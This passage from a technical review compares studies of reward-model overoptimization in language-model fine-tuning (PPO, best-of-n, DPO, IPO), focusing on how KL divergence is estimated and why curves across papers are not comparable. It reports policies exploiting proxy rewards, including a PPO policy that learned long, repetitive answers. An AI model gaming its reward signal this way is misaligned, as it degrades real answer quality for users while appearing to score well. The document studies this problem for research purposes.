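5. Their measures of quality would rank the same policies in the same order.

### Five studies side by side

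Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with publicly available models and tested a remedy. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A response that exploits one proxy's mistake may get a high score from that proxy alone, so they optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human labelers often disagree. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization of either combined score, even with flipped labels, but they did see it when they optimized the plain average. With PPO, preventing overoptimization of the combined scores also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably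 lowered the final quality.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online preference training using the same loss function, IPO. In the offline version, the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs. In the online version, it generates new pairs as it trains, and a proxy preference model picks the better response in each. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at a given KL, even though the comparison favored offline training by pooling its results from many settings and using only one setting for online training.

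The first table compares the set-ups. The model family determines the tokenizer.

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | GPT-3 (1.2B, 6B), tuned on human demonstrations | Pythia 1.4B, tuned on model-written demonstrations | Pythia (1B, 2.8B, 6.9B), tuned on Reddit summaries | T5X, after supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
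| Task | Instructions | Instructions | Reddit summaries | Summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, chatbot comparisons | Opening prompts from chatbot users |
| Tokenizer | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | T5 | Qwen3 |
| Method | PPO, best-of-n | PPO, best-of-n | DPO, IPO, SLiC | Online and offline IPO | Best-of-n, reweighted samples |
| Quality measure | Score from a 6B gold model | Score from a 7B gold model | GPT-4 win rate against human summaries | Win rate against a fixed policy, judged by a gold preference model | Score from a 70B gold model, in standard deviations |

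Tang and colleagues note that their curves aren't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because they measure win rate rather than reward score. The second table omits their conclusions, which concern two methods on the same dataset and don't depend on matching another study's KL values.

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
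|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 2 to 49 words in the printed answers to one riddle | At most 256 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens | At most 1,024 tokens |
| KL direction | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Both | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| Estimator | Best-of-n: formula. PPO: not stated | Best-of-n: formula. PPO: half the squared log-ratio | Not stated for KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Best-of-n: formula. Reweighting: exact over 8,192 samples |
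| Normalization | Best-of-n: per response. PPO: not stated | Best-of-n: per response. PPO: not stated | Not stated | Per response |
| KL range | Best-of-n: up to 10 nats. PPO: only in plots | Best-of-n: up to 8.4 nats. PPO: most plots stop at 150 | Only in plots | Best-of-n: up to 8 nats. Reweighting: not stated |
| KL at the peak | Only in plots | Only in plots | Only in plots | Only in plots |

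A developer would most want to compare the KL at which each curve peaks, but none of these four papers gives it as a number, so a reader has to measure it from a plot.

### Where the studies differ

The best-of-n results come closest to sharing an axis. Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues all calculate KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so 5.9 nats corresponds to n = 1,000 in each study. But this formula overstates the KL divergence when sampled answers repeat, as they probably do for "What geometric shape has 5 sides and 5 angles?", a prompt from Coste and colleagues.

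Even one paper can contain two KL scales. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each prompt. Best-of-8,192 returns the response with the highest proxy score in this pool, and the best-of-n formula gives a KL of 8.0 nats. Their reweighting method returns the same response when the weights are extreme enough, but they calculate its KL over the pool, where always picking one of 8,192 equally likely responses gives log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. On a plot, the two points would have the same gold reward but be one nat apart.

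Coste and colleagues warn that their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ because the algorithms and the KL calculations differ. The two KLs may also be measured from different reference distributions. They list a top-p setting of 0.9 for generating responses and 1.0 for PPO training. If best-of-n selects from responses sampled with top-p at 0.9, its formula gives the KL from that truncated distribution rather than the full one. Measuring from the full distribution would add at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, per token. Over a 100-token answer, this could add up to 10.5 nats, which is more than the whole best-of-n range in their plots.

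They also call the reference the "initial (pretrained)" model, although they first tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations. They probably mean the tuned model. If they mean the model before that tuning, K also includes the change from training on the demonstrations.

The reference models also differ across studies. One is a small model tuned only to summarize Reddit posts, while another is a recent general-purpose assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-response entropy on mathematics can differ eightfold between models of the same size, so a nat of KL could be a much larger change for one reference model than for another. None of the four papers in the second table reports the entropy of its reference model.

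The methods don't gain the same reward per nat of KL. Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL than best-of-n. Offline training adds another difficulty, because the preference data may not determine the KL. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The data compare A with B twice, and each wins once. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does one that almost always answers C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The first policy has a KL of 0.11 nats and the second about 2.3.

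Tang and colleagues nevertheless treat KL as a calibrated budget for comparing algorithms, whereas Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much different methods have optimized. The two positions are compatible if the budget is a limit on how much the policy changes. If a developer wants the best answers from a policy that stays within 5 nats of its reference, perhaps because that limit also restricts how much any behavior can change, then comparing online and offline training at 5 nats is the right test. The comparison doesn't show that both policies have optimized the proxy equally hard.

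Finally, average gold score and win rate can rank two policies differently. Suppose a judge compares each response with a fixed baseline response that has a gold score of 0, and always prefers the one with the higher score. One policy always scores 0.5, so its average is 0.5 and its win rate is 100%. Another scores 3 in 40% of its responses and −0.1 in the rest, so its average is 1.14 and its win rate is 40%. If training moved a policy from the first pattern to the second, its reward curve would rise while its win-rate curve fell, even on the same KL axis.

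### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the RL formula of Gao and colleagues also describes methods that train directly on preferences. They trained their three Pythia summarization models on 92,000 pairs of preferred and rejected summaries. They used three loss functions, all based on the quantity

x = β × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response)

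DPO minimizes log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps falling as x grows, but more and more slowly. IPO minimizes (x − 1)², which pulls x towards 1 from either side. SLiC minimizes the larger of 0 and 1 − x, so a pair contributes nothing to the loss once its x reaches 1. As with a KL penalty, a smaller β allows more KL. Seven values of β, three losses and three model sizes make 63 combinations, and the team also evaluated four checkpoints from partway through training.

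Each policy summarized 256 posts that it hadn't seen in training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the human-written one in the dataset, with the two presented in random order.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint tended to perform best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept rising. IPO reached lower KL than the other losses at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. A smaller set of experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue showed a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC.

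Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues, whose two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policy reached much higher KL than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy and started to decline almost immediately. The larger policy declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. One likely reason is that these methods have no separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies delay overoptimization.

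Length didn't account for the whole decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training loss, the curve of win rate against KL changed, but the policy still overoptimized.

They then fitted the RL formula, R = d(α − β log d), with win rate in place of gold reward. Here d = √K, where K is the KL divergence, and β is a fitted constant, not the coefficient in the loss. The typical error was half that of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues chose for best-of-n, did about as well as the RL formula. The fits therefore support using √K rather than K as the coordinate, but they don't show that DPO follows the RL formula specifically.

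The two formulas are hard to tell apart near the peak. If both curves peak at the same KL and height, they differ by at most 10% of that height between a quarter and twice the peak's KL. For a peak 20 percentage points above the starting win rate, that is at most 2 points. A win rate near 50% measured from 256 comparisons has a larger standard error, about 3 points.

The formula also gives zero at a KL of zero. This fits the rewards in Gao and colleagues' paper, which start at zero, but it doesn't fit win rates, because an untrained policy still wins some comparisons against human summaries. A win-rate curve therefore needs a constant for its starting level, and the formula that Rafailov and colleagues print doesn't include one.

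### Why a matching shape isn't a common scale

It is easy to take a good fit as evidence that two studies measure the same thing. But suppose one study's KL is always c times another's, for example because it divides by a fixed response length. Every d is then multiplied by √c. Both formulas of Gao and colleagues keep their form, with new constants:

- Best-of-n: α becomes α/√c, and β becomes β/c.
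- RL: α becomes (α + ½β log c)/√c, and β becomes β/√c.

The table uses invented coefficients and responses that are always 100 tokens long, so that c is 0.01.

| | Nats per response | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, α and β | 1 and 0.2 | 10 and 20 |
| Best-of-n, KL at the peak | 6.25 | 0.0625 |
| Best-of-n, gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| RL, α and β | 1 and 0.4 | 0.79 and 4 |
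| RL, KL at the peak | 20.1 | 0.201 |
| RL, gold reward at the peak | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Both columns describe the same data equally well. The KL at the peak changes by a factor of 100, while the height of the peak stays the same. You therefore can't tell from a good fit whether a paper's KL is a total or an average per token, and the fitted coefficients of two studies aren't comparable until their KL units match. An α of 10 doesn't indicate faster learning than an α of 1 if the first was fitted to per-token KL and the second to total KL.

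The same applies to the simpler claim that gold reward at first grows with √K. Aouad and colleagues say their theory explains this initial growth in Gao and colleagues' results. Multiplying K by c changes only the slope of a √K curve, so the agreement doesn't show whether the two studies' nats are equivalent.

Another tempting solution is to express each curve relative to its own peak. Let u be d divided by its value at the peak. The formulas then become

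Best-of-n: R / (R at the peak) = 2u − u²

RL: R / (R at the peak) = u(1 − log u)

Each formula has two constants, and rescaling the curves so that their peaks match in position and height removes both. The fitted curves from any two studies that use the same formula will then overlap exactly, whatever units the studies started with, so the apparent universal curve is a result of the rescaling.

Rafailov and colleagues also swapped the two models in the KL and plotted win rates against the square root of an approximate KL(π_ref ‖ π). They estimated this KL by averaging the log-ratio over preferred summaries in held-out data and reversing the sign. This assumes that the reference model, which had learned from preferred summaries, would write similar ones. The new plots closely matched the originals, with win rates rising and then falling. However, the two directions of KL can differ without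 limit, so the similarity of the plots doesn't make their horizontal axes interchangeable.

A distortion that isn't a constant factor would change the shape of a curve. For instance, if responses get longer during training, dividing by length shrinks later KL values more than earlier ones. A poor fit could reveal this, but the test isn't very sensitive, since the RL and best-of-n formulas fit the DPO results about equally well. A more convincing test would be to calculate the conversion factor first, from response lengths and estimators, and then check whether it predicts the KL at the other study's peak.

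### Converting one study's KL into another's

The PPO runs of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues are the best candidates for a conversion. The policies have 1.2 and 1.4 billion parameters, both follow instructions, and the gold reward models are almost the same size. Coste and colleagues also reproduced Gao and colleagues' findings that gold scores improve with more training data for the proxy and that longer optimization leads to more overoptimization.

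Most of their PPO plots stop at a KL of 150. To convert this value to a sequence KL, we need to know how they applied the estimator, which is half the squared log-ratio.

Suppose they squared the log-ratio of each whole response. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so K²/2 can't exceed 150, and K is at most 17.3 nats. If the log-ratios are normally distributed with the variance they would have for two normal distributions of equal width, the estimator gives K + K²/2 on average:

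| K (nats) | Half the squared log-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 16.3 | 150 |

No constant factor converts one column into the other. Coste and colleagues use a square-root scale for the horizontal axis, so distance along it would be roughly proportional to K at high values, not to √K. Their PPO curves would then differ in shape from those of Gao and colleagues even if the policies behaved identically.

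Now suppose they squared each token's log-ratio and added up the squares. Shah and colleagues describe token-by-token estimation as common practice, so this is at least as plausible. If a response uses all 256 tokens and the change is spread evenly over them, the same normal model gives a K of about 120 nats. If one token accounts for nearly all of the change, K is again only about 17 nats.

It is hard to believe that the KL was averaged over tokens rather than summed. The typical log-ratio would then be about 17 nats per token, making the average token tens of millions of times as likely under one model as under the other.

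A value of 150 could therefore mean about 16 nats or about 120, depending on a detail that the paper doesn't give. At 16 nats, these policies would be close to the 18-nat summarization policy whose output labelers still preferred to human summaries, while at 120 they would be far beyond it.

Response length also makes the conversion harder. The PPO policies that Coste and colleagues trained against a single proxy learned to write very long, repetitive answers. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, one policy repeated that the cloud "is the future of technology" until its answer stopped mid-sentence. The 256-token limit probably cut it off. If so, the measured KL leaves out whatever the policy would have written next.

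Gao and colleagues don't state how they estimated KL for PPO, and readers can measure their peaks only from plots. Even if we had both peaks in nats per response, we would still need the standard deviation σ of gold rewards among responses to the same prompt to judge whether the two policies had used their KL equally well. This is because the largest possible gain at a KL of K is σ√(2K) for normally distributed rewards. Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to a variance of one, but they don't say which responses they used. If the variance includes differences between prompts, σ is smaller than one by an unknown amount. Coste and colleagues don't report a spread.

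Both groups optimized the same proxies with PPO and with best-of-n, so their PPO results could be plotted without the missing KL estimator. For each PPO checkpoint, one could find the n at which best-of-n reaches the same proxy reward and use that n as the horizontal coordinate. This would express PPO's progress as an equivalent number of draws. The method works only up to the largest n each group tested, and it requires proxy rewards that both papers show only in plots.

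### Comparisons that hold up

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale of the KL axis. A curve that rises and then falls will still do so after any change of units that keeps the KL values in the same order. So we can safely say that several groups found overoptimization, with open and closed models, and with and without a separate reward model.

Peak heights can be compared just as safely when the policies share a reference model, a task and a quality measure. Tang and colleagues' finding that online training reaches a higher peak would hold even if their KL values were wrong by a factor of ten. Their claim that online training does better at the same KL also requires an estimator that treats both methods alike. The main result of Aouad and colleagues also concerns peak heights, which they plot against the number of preference comparisons. Their measurements stop at n = 8,192, so they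 would underestimate the height of any peak at a larger n.

KL values at the peak are comparable within one set-up. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares several loss functions for training 110-million-parameter policies to summarize from fixed preference pairs. All the losses reached their best win rate at the same KL, but at different values of β. KL was therefore a better common scale than β, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' finding that IPO had a lower KL at a given β. The policies shared a reference model, a dataset and an 11-billion-parameter judge. They also all trained offline, so a similar share of their KL may have come from changes that affect quality.

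Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is less reliable. The three Pythia models share a tokenizer and the same test prompts, but each has its own reference model, and the paper doesn't report the reference models' entropies. A large difference in KL between the smallest model and the others is probably real, but a small one between the two larger models could come from their references.

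Best-of-n curves from different studies can share an axis if it is labeled with the number of draws. But the number of draws at which the gold reward starts to fall depends on the proxy at least as much as on the policy. Coste and colleagues found it difficult to see overoptimization at up to 12,500 draws when all the labels were correct, but they saw it clearly after flipping a quarter of them. The policy, prompts and KL formula were the same in both cases. So even with a perfectly consistent axis, there would be no single KL at which answers start to get worse.

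The evidence doesn't support comparisons such as "DPO on summaries peaks at a lower KL than PPO on instructions". The estimator, reference, task, method and quality measure all change at once, and the papers don't contain enough information to correct for any of them.

### What a paper would need to report

Most of the missing information is cheap to collect, because researchers already have it while they are measuring KL. A paper that plots quality against KL would be much easier to compare with others if it included:

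- The direction of the KL and the exact estimator, with a statement of whether the program squares, adds or averages over tokens or over whole responses.
- The sequence KL in nats for every plotted point, in a table, with its standard error and the number of prompts and responses behind it.
- The average response length in tokens and bytes at each point, the length limit, and the share of responses that reached the limit.
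- The KL at each token position, or at least the amount in the first few tokens and the average rate afterwards.
- The exact reference checkpoint, its prompt template, and the temperature and top-p settings for both sampling and scoring.
- The reference model's entropy per response on the same prompts, separately for each type of task.
- The mean and spread of the proxy and gold rewards under the reference model, with the spread measured among responses to the same prompt. For win rates, the equivalent is the reference model's own win rate against the baseline.
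- A best-of-n curve from the same reference model and proxy, so that readers can convert the reward of a trained policy into an equivalent number of draws.

Researchers could cover most of this list by releasing a sample of responses from each checkpoint, with both models' log-probabilities for every token and the reward scores. Anyone could then recompute KL per response, per token or per byte, try a different estimator, or compute KL separately for the opening of a response and the rest. A few hundred responses per checkpoint would often be enough, though capturing rare responses with extreme log-ratios would require a larger sample. Estimating the reference model's entropy and reward spread would also require responses sampled from that model.
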